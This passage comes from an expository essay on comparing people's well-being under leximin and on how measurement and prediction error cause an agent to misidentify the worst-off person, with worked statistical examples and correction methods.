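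Harsanyi replied that such disagreements come from describing the alternatives in too little detail. Something caused Broome to value knowledge and the adviser to value money. Anyone exposed to the same causes would have the same preferences, so if we include the causes in the description of each life, everyone should rank the lives the same way.

Broome answers that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. Suppose that your preferences between comfort $c$ and excitement $e$ depend on your age $t$, and that this function represents them:

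$$U(c, e; t) = \frac{t}{100}\log c + \left(1 - \frac{t}{100}\right)\log e.$$

When you have more comfort than excitement, $U$ rises with age. This doesn't mean that you like getting older, because age is only there to determine how you trade comfort against excitement. Dividing the function by $t/100$ gives

$$V(c, e; t) = \log c + \left(\frac{100}{t} - 1\right)\log e,$$

which represents exactly the same preferences at every age, but falls as you get older (provided $e$ is above 1). Harsanyi's universal function has the same defect. It gives one ranking of lives for people with Broome's history and another for people with the adviser's, and does not say which ranking to use.

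Broome still has "no doubt" that we can compare people's well-being. In *Extended preferences* (1998), he takes the failure of this approach as a reason to reject the view that preferences are our only source of information about well-being.

Greaves and Lederman ask whether extended preferences could still work if people disagree. Suppose Makena and Laurence would each rather live in the city than in the village. Everyone would rather be Makena in the village than Laurence in the city, and Laurence in the village than Makena in the city. If we respect each person's preference about their own life and also unanimous preferences, then Makena in the city is better off than Makena in the village, who is better off than Laurence in the city, who is better off than Laurence in the village, who is better off than Makena in the city. The ranking is circular, so nobody is the worst-off.

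To avoid this, a theory has to ensure that everyone ranks Laurence's possible lives as Laurence does. Greaves and Lederman argue that every way of doing so has a serious drawback. The first is to overrule people's preferences about their own lives, but then well-being is no longer the same as getting what one prefers. The second is to hold that rational people never prefer a worse life to a better one, but if rational people still disagree about many lives, those lives are incomparable. In a population the size of a country, someone will disagree about almost any pair of lives, so leximin would hardly ever identify a worst-off person. The third is to define rationality so strictly that all disagreement disappears. This is circular, because a life is then better because rational people prefer it, and people count as rational only if they prefer the better life.

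Combining people's differing extended preferences into one ranking is also difficult. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman show that a problem related to Arrow's impossibility theorem arises again here. They recommend giving up a version of the independence condition.

### From each person's worst to their best

Another approach uses only each person's ordinary preferences and puts them on a common scale. Each person's worst outcome gets 0 and their best gets 1. If $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility now, $w_i$ the utility of the worst outcome for them and $b_i$ that of the best, the rescaled level is

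$$s_i = \frac{u_i - w_i}{b_i - w_i}.$$

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that anyone who identifies well-being with the satisfaction of preferences must compare people in this way. He reasoned that someone whose preferences are all fully satisfied cannot do any better by that standard, so everybody's best outcome is at the same level. But Hausman did not recommend the zero-to-one rule. According to Weintraub's account in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, he argued that the rule is unfair and that a view of well-being that allows only unfair comparisons is untenable.

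The rule could be unfair when combined with leximin. Two people live in identical flats. One wants little more than a quiet flat and is at 0.8 on her own scale, while the other dreams of a country estate and is at 0.3. Leximin gives priority to the second person, for the same reason that it gave more to people who need champagne to be content.

The rule also makes a person's level depend on outcomes that may never happen. Someone with a utility of 30 on a range from 0 to 100 has a level of 0.3. If a new possibility raises the top of the range to 150, their level drops to 0.2 and they could become the worst-off, although nothing in anyone's life has changed. This violates the independence condition in the theorems that lead to leximin.

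Weintraub rejects Hausman's claim that the zero-to-one rule is the only option, and adds that requiring comparisons to be ethically acceptable would also undermine other plausible views of well-being. Hausman had considered extended preferences as an alternative. According to *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he objected that we can learn from psychology which causes produce which preferences, but not how to convert a set of preferences and a state of the world into an impersonal measure of well-being.

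One can also fix the ends of the scale by judgement. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, describe a method that derives each person's utilities from their preferences between gambles. These preferences don't determine the zero or the unit of the utilities, so whoever makes the comparison has to choose both for every set of preferences. In one of their examples, two people have the same income, health and so on, but different preferences. One choice of zeros and units puts the first person at 50 and the second at 1, and another puts them at 1 and 11. Both choices are consistent with both people's preferences. Adler proposes using the same very good and very bad sets of circumstances to fix everybody's scale. This avoids the dependence on each person's dreams, but it assumes that people with different preferences are equally well off in each of those circumstances.

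### Primary goods and the least advantaged group

Rawls did not need to compare people's satisfactions, because he used an index of primary goods to compare what they have. List notes that comparing two people's incomes is unproblematic in principle, though income may not be what matters morally.

The difficulty is then how to weight the different goods, since one person may have more income than another but less authority at work. Arrow objected in 1973 that with more than one primary good, weighing them against each other is in principle as hard as comparing people's satisfactions.

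Rawls's answer in *A Theory of Justice* reduces the problem but does not fully solve it. His theory guarantees everyone the same basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity before the difference principle applies, so these do not need weights. This leaves mainly income, wealth and the powers that come with social positions, and he expected people who have more of one to have more of the others. He thought that only the least advantaged group needs an index, since we only need to know that everyone else has more. For this group he would ask which combination of goods it would be rational for a representative member to prefer, and he admitted that this relies on intuitive estimates. But if the goods do not go together as he expected, we need the weights to identify the least advantaged group.

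Rawls defined the least advantaged as a group because he used the difference principle to judge institutions, such as property law and the tax system, by the lifetime prospects that come with each social position. An individual may be the worst off because of an accident or a failed business, and someone else may be the worst off next year. Rawls thought it a mistake to track individuals' changing positions and require every change to be just. He accepted whatever distribution results when institutions are just and people follow the rules.

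Rawls also had a practical reason for using a group, which was that philosophical arguments can't support ever finer distinctions, so at some point a rough cut-off has to be enough. Who belongs to the group depends on which institutions are in place. Averaging over a group also reduces some measurement errors, although this was not Rawls's reason for using one. His definition is of little help to an agent that must decide whether Ana or Ben gets ten points, since both might well belong to the least advantaged group.

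### Capabilities

Sen objected to comparing people by their primary goods because people differ in what they can do with them, as in his example of the disabled person. He developed the capability approach, which compares what people are able to do and be, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum extended it. Nussbaum defends a specific list of capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation and play, while Sen has preferred to leave the choice of capabilities to democratic discussion.

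A list still needs weights before leximin can use it to find the worst-off person. Adler and Decancq know of no ready-made theory in the capability literature that supplies them. In practice, researchers mostly take a simple weighted average, as the United Nations does in its Human Development Index, or use statistical techniques such as principal component analysis. The statistical techniques can show that health and schooling vary together, but this is not evidence about which matters more. The OECD's Better Life Index lets visitors to its website choose the weights.

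### Equivalent income

Economists including Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet have developed measures that take the weights from each person's own preferences. The best known is equivalent income. To find someone's equivalent income, we fix a reference level for everything except income, such as perfect health, and ask what income at that level the person would find exactly as good as their present life. In symbols, a person with income $y$ and health $h$ has the equivalent income $y^*$ for which

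$$(y, h) \sim (y^*, h_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\sim$ means that this person is indifferent between the two. A patient who earns €2,000 a month and would give up €700 of it to be cured has an equivalent income of €1,300.

Perfect health is an appealing reference point because, if nobody is ill, it seems reasonable to compare people by income without asking how much each of them cares about health. But it has the awkward consequence that if two people have the same income and the same illness, the one who minds it less counts as better off, even if they mind it less only because they have given up hope.

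Measures of this kind also provide a third argument for leximin, besides those from limited information and Hammond's condition. It concerns the "money metric", a close relative of equivalent income that measures well-being by the income a person would need at fixed prices to be as well off as now. Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson observed in 1988 that, under this measure, a rule giving extra but limited weight to the worse-off can reject a transfer of goods from a richer to a poorer person, because the richer person may value the goods highly and the poorer one hardly at all. Only a rule with absolute priority for the worst-off approves every such transfer. Blackorby and Donaldson concluded that the measure was flawed, but Adler and Decancq report that Fleurbaey and Maniquet took the same result as a justification for leximin or maximin. Kristof Bosmans and colleagues have since questioned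 whether a rule should approve all such transfers, because some are very wasteful.

### Two people and five answers

Suppose Farah has €1,200 a month and perfect health, which scores 100. Georg has €2,400 a month and a chronic illness that lowers his health score to 50. Farah would need €1,800 a month to find life with Georg's health as good as her present life. Georg minds his illness more, and would find perfect health with €900 a month as good as his present life. The two indexes in the table use an income scale on which €3,000 counts as 100.

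| Standard | Farah | Georg | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €1,200 | €2,400 | Farah |
| Index: 50% income, 50% health | 70 | 65 | Georg |
| Index: 60% income, 40% health | 64 | 68 | Farah |
| Equivalent income, perfect health as reference | €1,200 | €900 | Georg |
| Equivalent income, Georg's health as reference | €1,800 | €2,400 | Farah |

Shifting ten points of weight from health to income changes which of the two people is worse off, and so does changing the reference point. In either case, leximin then gives all of the priority to the other person.

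Farah and Georg's own preferences don't settle which of them is worse off, because each would rather have the other's income and health. Georg's €2,400 is more than the €1,800 Farah would need, and Farah's €1,200 is more than the €900 Georg would need.

We might at least hope to agree that someone with more income and better health than another person is better off. But this conflicts with respecting preferences, as Fleurbaey and Alain Trannoy proved in 2003. Suppose that Georg prefers €1,100 with a health score of 99 to €2,500 with a score of 51, which fits what he has told us so far. Then:

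- Farah with €2,400 and a score of 50 is better off than Farah with €1,200 and a score of 100, by her own preferences.
- Farah with €1,200 and 100 is better off than Georg with €1,100 and 99, because she has more of both.
- Georg with €1,100 and 99 is better off than Georg with €2,500 and 51, by his own preferences.
- Georg with €2,500 and 51 is better off than Farah with €2,400 and 50, because he has more of both.

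This is another circle. Equivalent income avoids it by applying the "more of both" principle only at the reference point, where everyone has the same health and more income always counts as better. A capability index avoids it by overruling some of Farah's and Georg's preferences.

More data would not help, because the example already gives every relevant fact, including both incomes, both health scores and both people's preferences, without error. In the first section's equation, the disagreement is about which quantity counts as the true level $t_i$, not about the errors added to it. A perfect survey would accurately measure whichever quantity someone had chosen, but it would not settle which one to choose.

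Data can show how often the choice matters. Koen Decancq and Dirk Neumann compared five ways of measuring well-being for about 20,000 people in Germany. According to Adler and Decancq, the two measures based on preferences picked out similar people as the bottom tenth. Income, an objective index and reported life satisfaction each differed more from these two than the two did from each other. (Life satisfaction has the further problem that people may use the answer scale differently.)

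### When people cannot rank their own lives

So far we have assumed that Georg knows exactly what perfect health is worth to him, but many people don't know this about themselves. Burone and Decancq (2026) argue in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* that measuring their well-being requires a further moral choice.

They surveyed 2,050 Dutch adults in 2022. Each compared their own life with an imaginary one that had perfect health and social relations but only half the income. Depending on the answer, the next question raised or lowered the imaginary income, for up to ten rounds. Respondents could also answer "I don't know", which ended the questions. For the 26% who did, the survey gives only a range of equivalent incomes.

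Suppose that Georg is sure that his present life is better than perfect health on €600, and worse than perfect health on €1,600, but can't rank anything in between. Farah's equivalent income is still €1,200. To say who is worse off we have to turn Georg's range into one number. Burone and Decancq show that, under four conditions, the number must be

$$w = (1 - \alpha)\,\underline{y} + \alpha\,\overline{y},$$

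where $\underline{y}$ and $\overline{y}$ are the ends of the range and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Georg is worse off than Farah if $\alpha$ is below 0.6 and better off if it is above. Nothing in the four conditions determines $\alpha$.

The exact formula depends on a condition that builds in a fixed weight and a straight-line trade-off, so someone could reasonably prefer another formula. A choice is needed even without this condition, because any complete ranking has to put Georg above Farah, below her or level with her, and his preferences don't determine which.

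In the Dutch data, fewer than half of the people in the bottom tenth at $\alpha = 0$ were still there at $\alpha = 1$ (the paper gives both 42% and 45%).

| | Bottom tenth at $\alpha = 0$ | Bottom tenth at $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "I don't know" | 65% | 20% |
| Average monthly income | €1,606 | €1,075 |
| Average health score | 57 | 59 |

Using the lower end of the range gave priority to people who were unsure, many of whom had fairly ordinary incomes (the average for the whole sample was €1,798), and pushed out people whose low well-being was clear. This happened even though using the lower end seems cautious, since it protects anyone who might be badly off.

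Some of this effect may come from the procedure. Someone who answers "I don't know" to the first question gets a range from zero up to their full income, so at $\alpha = 0$ they count as having nothing. A few more questions might have narrowed that range a lot. Burone and Decancq take "I don't know" answers as a sign of real difficulty, because people who gave them took longer to respond. But people who found the questions unclear also answered "I don't know" more often, which suggests that some were just confused.

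About 88% of pairs of respondents were ranked in the same order at every value of $\alpha$, as long as both people had the same value. This share barely changed after the first round, so more questions did little to settle the rest. As with approximate maximin, one can accept only the rankings that hold at every value of $\alpha$ and leave the others open. Burone and Decancq suggest directing help to people who are among the worst-off at both ends of the range. They also warn that respondents who learn that $\alpha$ is low will have a reason to say that they don't know.

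## Statistical models of error in picking the worst-off

Suppose the disputes about comparing people's well-being are settled, and everyone has a true level on a single scale. An agent applying leximin still has only estimates of those levels. Simple statistical models show how often random error makes the agent pick the wrong person as the worst-off, and how much better off that person tends to be than the person who is truly worst-off.

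### A hundred people, one interview each

Take the first section's equation and leave out the systematic error:

$$x_i = t_i + e_i.$$

The true levels $t_i$ follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$. The errors $e_i$ are also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_e$, and they are independent of the true levels and of each other. The reliability of the estimates is the share of their variation that comes from true differences between people:

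$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

It is 1 if there is no error and close to 0 if the estimates are almost all noise. If true levels and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, it is one half.

Suppose that in this last case someone's estimate is three points below average. The three points are the sum of a true difference and an error. The two vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the gap, and we should expect the person to be only 1.5 points below average. For other values of $\rho$, the expected true level lies on a straight line whose slope is the covariance of $t_i$ and $x_i$ divided by the variance of $x_i$. That ratio is the reliability, so

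$$E[t_i \mid x_i] = \mu + \rho\,(x_i - \mu).$$

Now suppose an agent interviews 100 people whose average level is 0. The lowest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest true level averages −2.51. The estimates are more spread out than the true levels, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the lowest estimate averages −3.55. The person with the lowest estimate has a true level that averages half that, −1.77.

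The agent therefore thinks the person it picked is much worse off than they are, and it usually overlooks somebody who is even worse off. A level of −1.77 is about what we would expect for the fourth worst-off person in the hundred.

For $n$ people, write $c_n$ for the average distance of the lowest of $n$ standard normal draws below zero. Then the three averages are:

- lowest estimate: $\mu - c_n\,\sigma_t/\sqrt{\rho}$
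- true level of the person it belongs to: $\mu - c_n\,\sigma_t\sqrt{\rho}$
- true floor: $\mu - c_n\,\sigma_t$

*Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral, which for the most extreme draw is $c_n = n\int x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\phi(x)\,dx$, where $\phi$ is the bell curve and $\Phi$ is the share of it below $x$. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation $(0.2069\ln\ln n + 0.942)^4$, which is 2.50 for 100 people.

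Better data help, though slowly. Raising the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 requires halving the standard deviation of the error. The person the agent picks then has an expected true well-being of −2.24 instead of −1.77, which is still above the floor.

### Larger populations

The table keeps the reliability at one half and changes only the number of people.

| People | Lowest estimate | True level of its owner | True floor | Chance that the owner is the worst-off |
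|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.80 | −0.40 | −0.56 | 75% |
| 100 | −3.55 | −1.77 | −2.51 | about 22% |
| 1,000,000 | −6.88 | −3.44 | −4.86 | about 3% |

Identifying the worst-off person gets harder as the population grows, because people near the bottom are closer together. The average gap between the worst-off and the second worst-off is 1.13 with two people, 0.36 with a hundred and 0.20 with a million, while the standard deviation of the errors stays at 1. The agent also has more people to confuse with the worst-off person. About seven people in the hundred have a true level less than one point above the average level of the worst-off person, compared with about 56 in the million, and a moderately large downward error can put any of them at the bottom of the list.

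As the population grows, the chance of correctly identifying the worst-off person falls towards zero. This is because the extremes of two normal variables with less than perfect correlation become independent in the limit, a result that *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II* credits to Masaaki Sibuya. More reliable estimates slow the decline but cannot prevent it.

The estimates are still useful in a large population. In the population of a million, fewer than 300 people have a true level below −3.44. So as the population grows, an agent gets better at finding somebody very badly off but worse at finding the single worst-off person, which is what leximin requires. The average gap between the true level of the person it picks and the lowest true level grows from 0.73 points in a population of a hundred to 1.42 in a million.

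An agent is more likely to help the worst-off person if it can help several people at once. Statisticians call the true value paired with a ranked estimate its "concomitant". *Joint distribution of maxima of concomitants* (Joshi and Nagaraja, 1995) relates the most extreme true value among the top $k$ estimates to the most extreme among the rest. For normal data, the results indicate how large $k$ must be for the selected group to contain a value close to the true extreme.

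### Why the lowest of several unbiased estimates is too low

The lowest estimate is biased downward even if the errors do not follow a bell curve. Suppose that every estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repeated measurements. The estimate for the person who is truly worst-off then averages that person's true level, which is the floor. The lowest estimate is never higher than that person's estimate and is sometimes lower, so its average is below the floor. Nobody's true level is below the floor, so the lowest estimate is, on average, at least as far below the true level of the person it belongs to as it is below the floor. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives the same proof for the highest of several estimates.

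For example, suppose two people are both at 50, and each interview is off by ten points, equally often up and down. At least one of the two estimates is 40 in three cases out of four, and both are 60 in the fourth, so the lower estimate averages 45 even though neither interview is biased.

The bias arises only if the two people's errors sometimes differ. If both people always have the same error, perhaps because the interviewer visits everyone in the same lean month, both estimates are 40 half the time and 60 the other half, and the lower one averages 50. The agent's figure for the floor is then wrong every time but unbiased.

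This problem affects estimates of how the world's poorest people live. Household surveys typically ask about food eaten in the past week or two, and in income surveys some people report zero or negative income for the period. Ravallion (2016), in *Are the world's poorest being left behind?*, argues that the lowest recorded figure is therefore a poor guide to the lowest level at which anybody usually lives. He wanted to know whether this floor had risen, which standard poverty counts do not show. He connects this question to Rawls and to leximin.

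Ravallion's estimate of the floor is a weighted average of the recorded consumption of everyone below some cut-off $y^*$. Each weight represents the probability that a given figure is the true floor, and in his main version the weights are proportional to how far each person is below the cut-off. If the cut-off is $1.25 a day and the four people below it report $0.25, $0.50, $0.75 and $1.00, their gaps are $1.00, $0.75, $0.50 and $0.25. The weights are then 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the estimated floor is $0.50, twice the lowest report.

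With this method, Ravallion estimated that the floor in developing countries averaged about $0.67 a day from 1981 to 2011. It rose only from $0.59 to $0.68 over that time, while average consumption rose from $2.70 to $5.23.

The estimated level depends a good deal on the cut-off, and falls to $0.55 with a cut-off of $1.00. The weights also don't depend on how noisy the survey is. If the four reports in the example were perfectly accurate, the floor would be $0.25, but the method would still return $0.50. Ravallion acknowledges that he did not derive the estimator from a model of the errors. The estimator also doesn't identify anyone who lives at the level it gives, so it could be enough for comparing two policies but not for deciding whom to help.

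### Comparing options measured with different precision

If an agent estimates well-being equally well in every option, and people's true levels are similarly spread out in each, the lowest estimate in each option is too low by about the same amount. The bias therefore mostly cancels out when leximin compares these estimates.

The downward bias in the lowest estimate does not cancel if the agent knows more about one option than another. Suppose two options each affect 100 people, and true levels have a standard deviation of 1 in both. The agent's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first option and 2 for the second. The lowest true level averages −2.51 in both options, but the lowest estimates average −2.80 and −5.61, so leximin will nearly always prefer the first. Even if the second option made everybody two points better off, its lowest estimate would average −3.61, still below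 the first option's. Leximin could therefore favour a programme with years of good records over a new one with only a rough pilot survey, even though the new one does far more for the worst-off.

Choosing among the options adds a bias in the opposite direction. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a decision-maker who always takes the option with the highest estimated value. Overestimated options are more likely to be chosen, so the chosen option tends to be worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options and independent normal errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with ten options by 1.54.

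The curse is weaker if the options' true values differ. In a correction to that paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three options whose true values are spaced one standard deviation of the error apart. The decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation.) If the options are spaced two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21.

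Both biases affect an agent that applies leximin to estimates. It takes the lowest estimate within each option, which is too low, and then chooses the option where that estimate is highest, which pushes the figure up. Suppose that all the options are equally good, and that the lowest estimates are roughly normally distributed, with a mean six points below the true minimum and a standard deviation of four points. With two options, choosing the higher estimate adds about 2.2 points, so the agent's figure is still nearly four points too low. With ten options, the choice adds 6.2 points and the biases almost cancel. With thirty, it adds around two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, so the figure is about two points too high. An agent that searches through thousands of plans should therefore expect to overestimate how well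 off the worst-off will be under its chosen plan.

### When some people are harder to measure

The optimizer's curse often leads to disappointment without changing the decision, because correcting every estimate equally doesn't change their order, though the order can change if some estimates are more precise than others and so need different corrections.

One comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box contains 50 coins, and its label is exact. The other nine contain 45 coins each, but their labels can be off by up to 19 in either direction. When the commenter generated the labels at random, the highest read 60, so anyone who trusted the labels would have chosen a box with 45 coins over the one with 50.

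The same thing can happen at the bottom of a list of people. Suppose that the true levels of 100 people have a standard deviation of 1. The agent estimates the levels of 90 of them from good records, with an error of 0.5, and the other ten from a short phone call each, with an error of 2. The ten are no worse off than the rest on average, so one of them is the true worst-off person 10% of the time. But one of the ten has the lowest estimate about two thirds of the time. In those cases, the lowest estimate averages around −4.1, while the person's true level averages about −0.8, and roughly a fifth of the population is worse off than that.

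Reliability is 0.8 for the 90 people with good records and 0.2 for the ten assessed by phone. An estimate of −3 for one of the 90 implies an expected true level of −2.4, while an estimate of −4 for one of the ten implies only −0.8. Leximin applied to the raw estimates gives priority to the person estimated at −4. Ranking people by expected true level, a correction discussed in the next section, would instead give priority to the person estimated at −3.

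The mistake would favour people whom the agent knows little about, but it could still harm some of them. If the agent is equally ignorant about everybody in a group, some members will look much better off than they are. A person whose true level is −2.5, and whose estimate has a standard error of 2, has about a one in ten chance of appearing to be above average.

### Predictions from a proxy

So far the estimates have been noisy measurements of each person's own level. Many agencies instead predict people's levels from proxies, such as their income, age or employment history. Suppose that such a prediction is calibrated, which means that people who get the same prediction have an average true level equal to it. Writing $\hat{t}_i$ for the prediction, we have

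$$t_i = \hat{t}_i + r_i,$$

where the error $r_i$ averages zero at every value of $\hat{t}_i$. A noisy measurement is the true level plus an error, whereas here the true level is the prediction plus an error. This makes predictions less spread out than true levels, and it removes the winner's curse. If the lowest prediction is −1.8, its owner is at −1.8 on average.

The agent still picks the wrong person just as often, because finding the worst-off depends on how closely the estimates correlate with the true levels. In the same example of 100 people, with a prediction that explains half of the variation in true levels, the lowest prediction averages −1.77. The true level of the person with that prediction also averages −1.77, while the true floor averages −2.51. Both true levels are the same as with the noisy interviews, so calibration has corrected the agent's belief about the person it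 picked without improving the pick. The lowest prediction is now above the true floor, whereas the lowest interview estimate was below it.

Using both kinds of estimate in one comparison is therefore risky. Suppose an agent uses noisy interviews to measure how people live now, and predicts how they would live after a reform that in fact changes nothing. The estimated floor is −3.55 now and −1.77 after the reform. Leximin would recommend the reform because of how the agent obtained the numbers.

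A calibrated prediction also misses people whose hardship the proxy does not show. A prediction from income may be right on average for people who earn as much as Arrow's haemophiliac and still be far too high for him. If a prediction explains 15% of the variation in well-being, someone 2.5 standard deviations below average will, on average, be predicted to be less than 0.4 standard deviations below it. About a sixth of the population would have a lower prediction, although fewer than one person in a hundred is actually worse off than that person.

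Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, use the normal version of this model to calculate how many of the worst-off an agency finds. The agency wants to reach the worst-off share $\beta$ of the population and can screen a share $\alpha$, so it screens the people with the lowest predictions. The proportion of the worst-off that it reaches is

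$$V = \frac{\Phi_2\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha),\ \Phi^{-1}(\beta);\ \sqrt{R^2}\big)}{\beta}.$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of the variation in true levels that the predictions explain, and $\Phi_2$ is the probability that two normal variables with the stated correlation both fall below their cut-offs. If the predictions explain none of this variation, the agency reaches a proportion $\alpha$ of the worst-off, the same as if it chose people at random.

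Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also trained a model on German administrative records to predict how long newly registered jobseekers would stay unemployed. It explained 15% of the variation, which they say is typical for such predictions. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year. Screening the 10% of jobseekers predicted to stay unemployed longest would find 28% of these spells, and screening the top quarter would find 56%. These figures are somewhat higher than the 23% and 47%, approximately, that the normal formula gives. To find three quarters of the long-term unemployed, the agency would still have to screen about 40% of all jobseekers.

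They conclude that in most realistic conditions an agency reaches more of the worst-off by screening slightly more people than by improving $R^2$ by an equally small amount, unless screening costs much more. This is encouraging for a programme that aims at a broad group and can look more closely at whoever it screens, but less helpful to an agent with a single benefit to give. The measure also treats everyone below the cut-off alike, so missing the very worst-off person counts the same as missing someone just under the line.

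Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, model an agency that aims to maximise total well-being. Everybody who is badly off enough gains the same amount from aid, and the agency ranks people by their estimated probability of being that badly off. The loss due to estimation error is then at most the sum of the errors for the people it wrongly includes or excludes. Errors about anyone else cause no loss, and many small errors near the cut-off add up to a small loss. Under leximin, however, wrongly excluding one person can prevent any improvement in the floor, as happened when the agent in the first section helped Carla instead of Ana.

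### Errors that do not follow the bell curve

The normal model assumes that everyone's estimate contains some error and that its size does not depend on how well off the person is. Poverty data often violate both assumptions. In *Partial Identification of Poverty Measures with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, Chavez-Martin del Campo (2006) instead assumes that most records are correct and some are wrong by an unknown amount. He cites a study in which the estimated share of Mexicans in poverty was 14% or 76.6%, depending on how the researchers adjusted for misreporting.

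If we know only that at most 1% of the records are wrong, the true share of people below a poverty line is within one percentage point of the recorded share. But we can say almost nothing about the floor, meaning the well-being of the worst-off person. With 100 people, one record may be wrong. If the lowest record is wrong, the floor could be as high as the second-lowest record. If the wrong record belongs to someone who appears comfortable, that person could be at the bottom of the scale.

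In the normal model, a lower estimate always means a lower expected true level. But if a few records contain gross errors, such as typing errors or misunderstood questions, an estimate far below all the others may be more likely to come from such an error than from exceptional hardship, and leximin gives that record the most influence.

### Small errors with large consequences

Two features of leximin make estimation error more serious. The first is that it violates continuity. Suppose an agent estimates two people's levels as 3 and 100 under one option, and 3.01 each under another, so it chooses the second. If the person estimated at 3 is really at 3.02, the first option is better for both people, and an error of 0.02 has led the agent to reject it.

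Henzinger and colleagues prove a limit on how far such errors can mislead an agent about the floor. If every estimate is within $\delta$ of the truth, the value at each place in the sorted list is also within $\delta$ of its true value. So if two estimated floors differ by more than $2\delta$, leximin ranks them correctly, and if it ranks them wrongly, the true floor of the option it picks is at most $2\delta$ below that of the other. The result does not limit how much everyone else can lose from a mistake. To be sure of the order in this example, the agent would need every estimate to be accurate to within 0.005.

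With ordinary measurement error, the agent would usually choose the first option. Suppose the true levels are 3 and 100 in the first option and 3.01 and 3.01 in the second, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The person at 100 is irrelevant, and the other three are about equally likely to have the lowest estimate because their levels are almost equal. Two of them are in the second option, so the agent rejects it about two thirds of the time. An option with more people near the bottom has more chances to produce a very low estimate, so the winner's curse biases the choice against it. Many people would welcome the mistake in this case, but the same bias would make the agent less likely to choose an option that raised many people to just above the current floor.

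The second feature is that leximin compares the second worst-off people only when the worst-off people in the two options are exactly tied. If an agent estimates the levels in the two options separately and the errors are continuous, the probability of an exact tie is zero. Even if the agent rounds to two decimal places, two estimates of the same level, each with a standard error of 1, match only about 0.3% of the time.

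Suppose one option gives two people 20 and 30, and another gives them 20 and 60. Leximin should choose the second, but the estimates for the two 20s might be 19.6 and 20.3. The agent picks whichever option has the higher estimate for its worst-off person, so with errors of this size the choice is close to random, even though the other person would get 30 points more from the second option. In effect, the agent follows maximin, and strong Pareto, the condition that made leximin preferable to maximin, no longer influences its choices.

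Ties do survive if the worst-off person's situation is the same in both options and the agent uses the same estimate for both. When the agent in the first section chose between helping Ben and helping Carla, Ana's level was 30 under both options, and her estimate would have been 38 under both. An error in that estimate can still hide that she is the worst-off, but it cannot break the tie. A coarse scale also produces ties, since many people may give the same answer on a scale from 0 to 10. Those ties may conceal real differences in level, just as continuous estimates create differences where there are none. Treating small differences as ties would bring the second worst-off back into consideration, but someone would first have to choose a threshold for what counts as small.

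## Methods for correcting the estimates and the choice

Leximin gives priority to the person with the lowest estimated well-being, and that estimate is usually too low. An agent can adjust the estimates before applying the rule, or relax the rule so that tiny differences no longer decide the outcome. It can also collect more data if the people it is trying to help can wait.

### Shrinking the estimates

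Shrinkage replaces each estimate $x_i$ with the expected true level from the previous section, $\mu + \rho_i(x_i - \mu)$, where $\rho_i$ is the reliability of that person's estimate. Less reliable estimates therefore move further towards the average. The five estimates in the first section's table average 46.2. With a reliability of 0.6, shrinkage raises Carla's estimate from 29 to 36, Ben's from 36 to 40 and Ana's from 38 to 41. Carla's estimate is now closer to her true level of 50, but it is still the lowest, so she still gets the ten points. Shrinkage never changes the order of equally reliable estimates.

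Unequal reliability can change how people rank. In the previous section's example, 90 people had good records (reliability 0.8) and ten were assessed by phone (reliability 0.2). One of those ten had the lowest raw estimate far too often.

Shrinkage replaces this error with the opposite one. The shrunken estimates have a standard deviation of 0.89 for the 90 people and 0.45 for the ten assessed by phone, so the lowest estimate averages about −2.2 among the 90 and −0.7 among the ten. One of the ten now comes last less than once in a thousand times. Someone assessed by phone would need a raw estimate of −11 to reach −2.2 after shrinkage, which is very unlikely even for a person whose true level is −2.5.

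Each individual comparison is still reasonable. There is about a 95% probability that someone with good records and an estimate of −3 is worse off than someone with a phone estimate of −4. But an agent that always ranks people this way will almost never help any of the ten, even in the 10% of populations where one of them is the worst-off person.

The corrected estimate also depends on which average we shrink towards. People without records may be worse off than people with them. If the ten average −1 instead of 0, a phone estimate of −4 implies an expected level of −1.6 instead of −0.8. A drawback of using separate averages is that two people who give identical answers can get different priority because they belong to different groups.

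### Which ranks are possible

Magne Mogstad, Joseph Romano, Azeem Shaikh and Daniel Wilhelm developed confidence sets for ranks, which give each person a range of possible ranks instead of a single best guess. *csranks* (2024) describes a software package that implements their methods, and illustrates the methods by ranking countries on their students' test scores.

The method first computes an interval for the difference between each pair of people, wide enough that all the intervals are correct together with a probability of, say, 95%. If the whole interval for a pair lies on one side of zero, one person is definitely worse off than the other. If $a$ people are definitely worse off than Ben and $b$ are definitely better off, then Ben's place from the bottom is between $a + 1$ and $n - b$. Anyone with $a = 0$ could be the worst-off.

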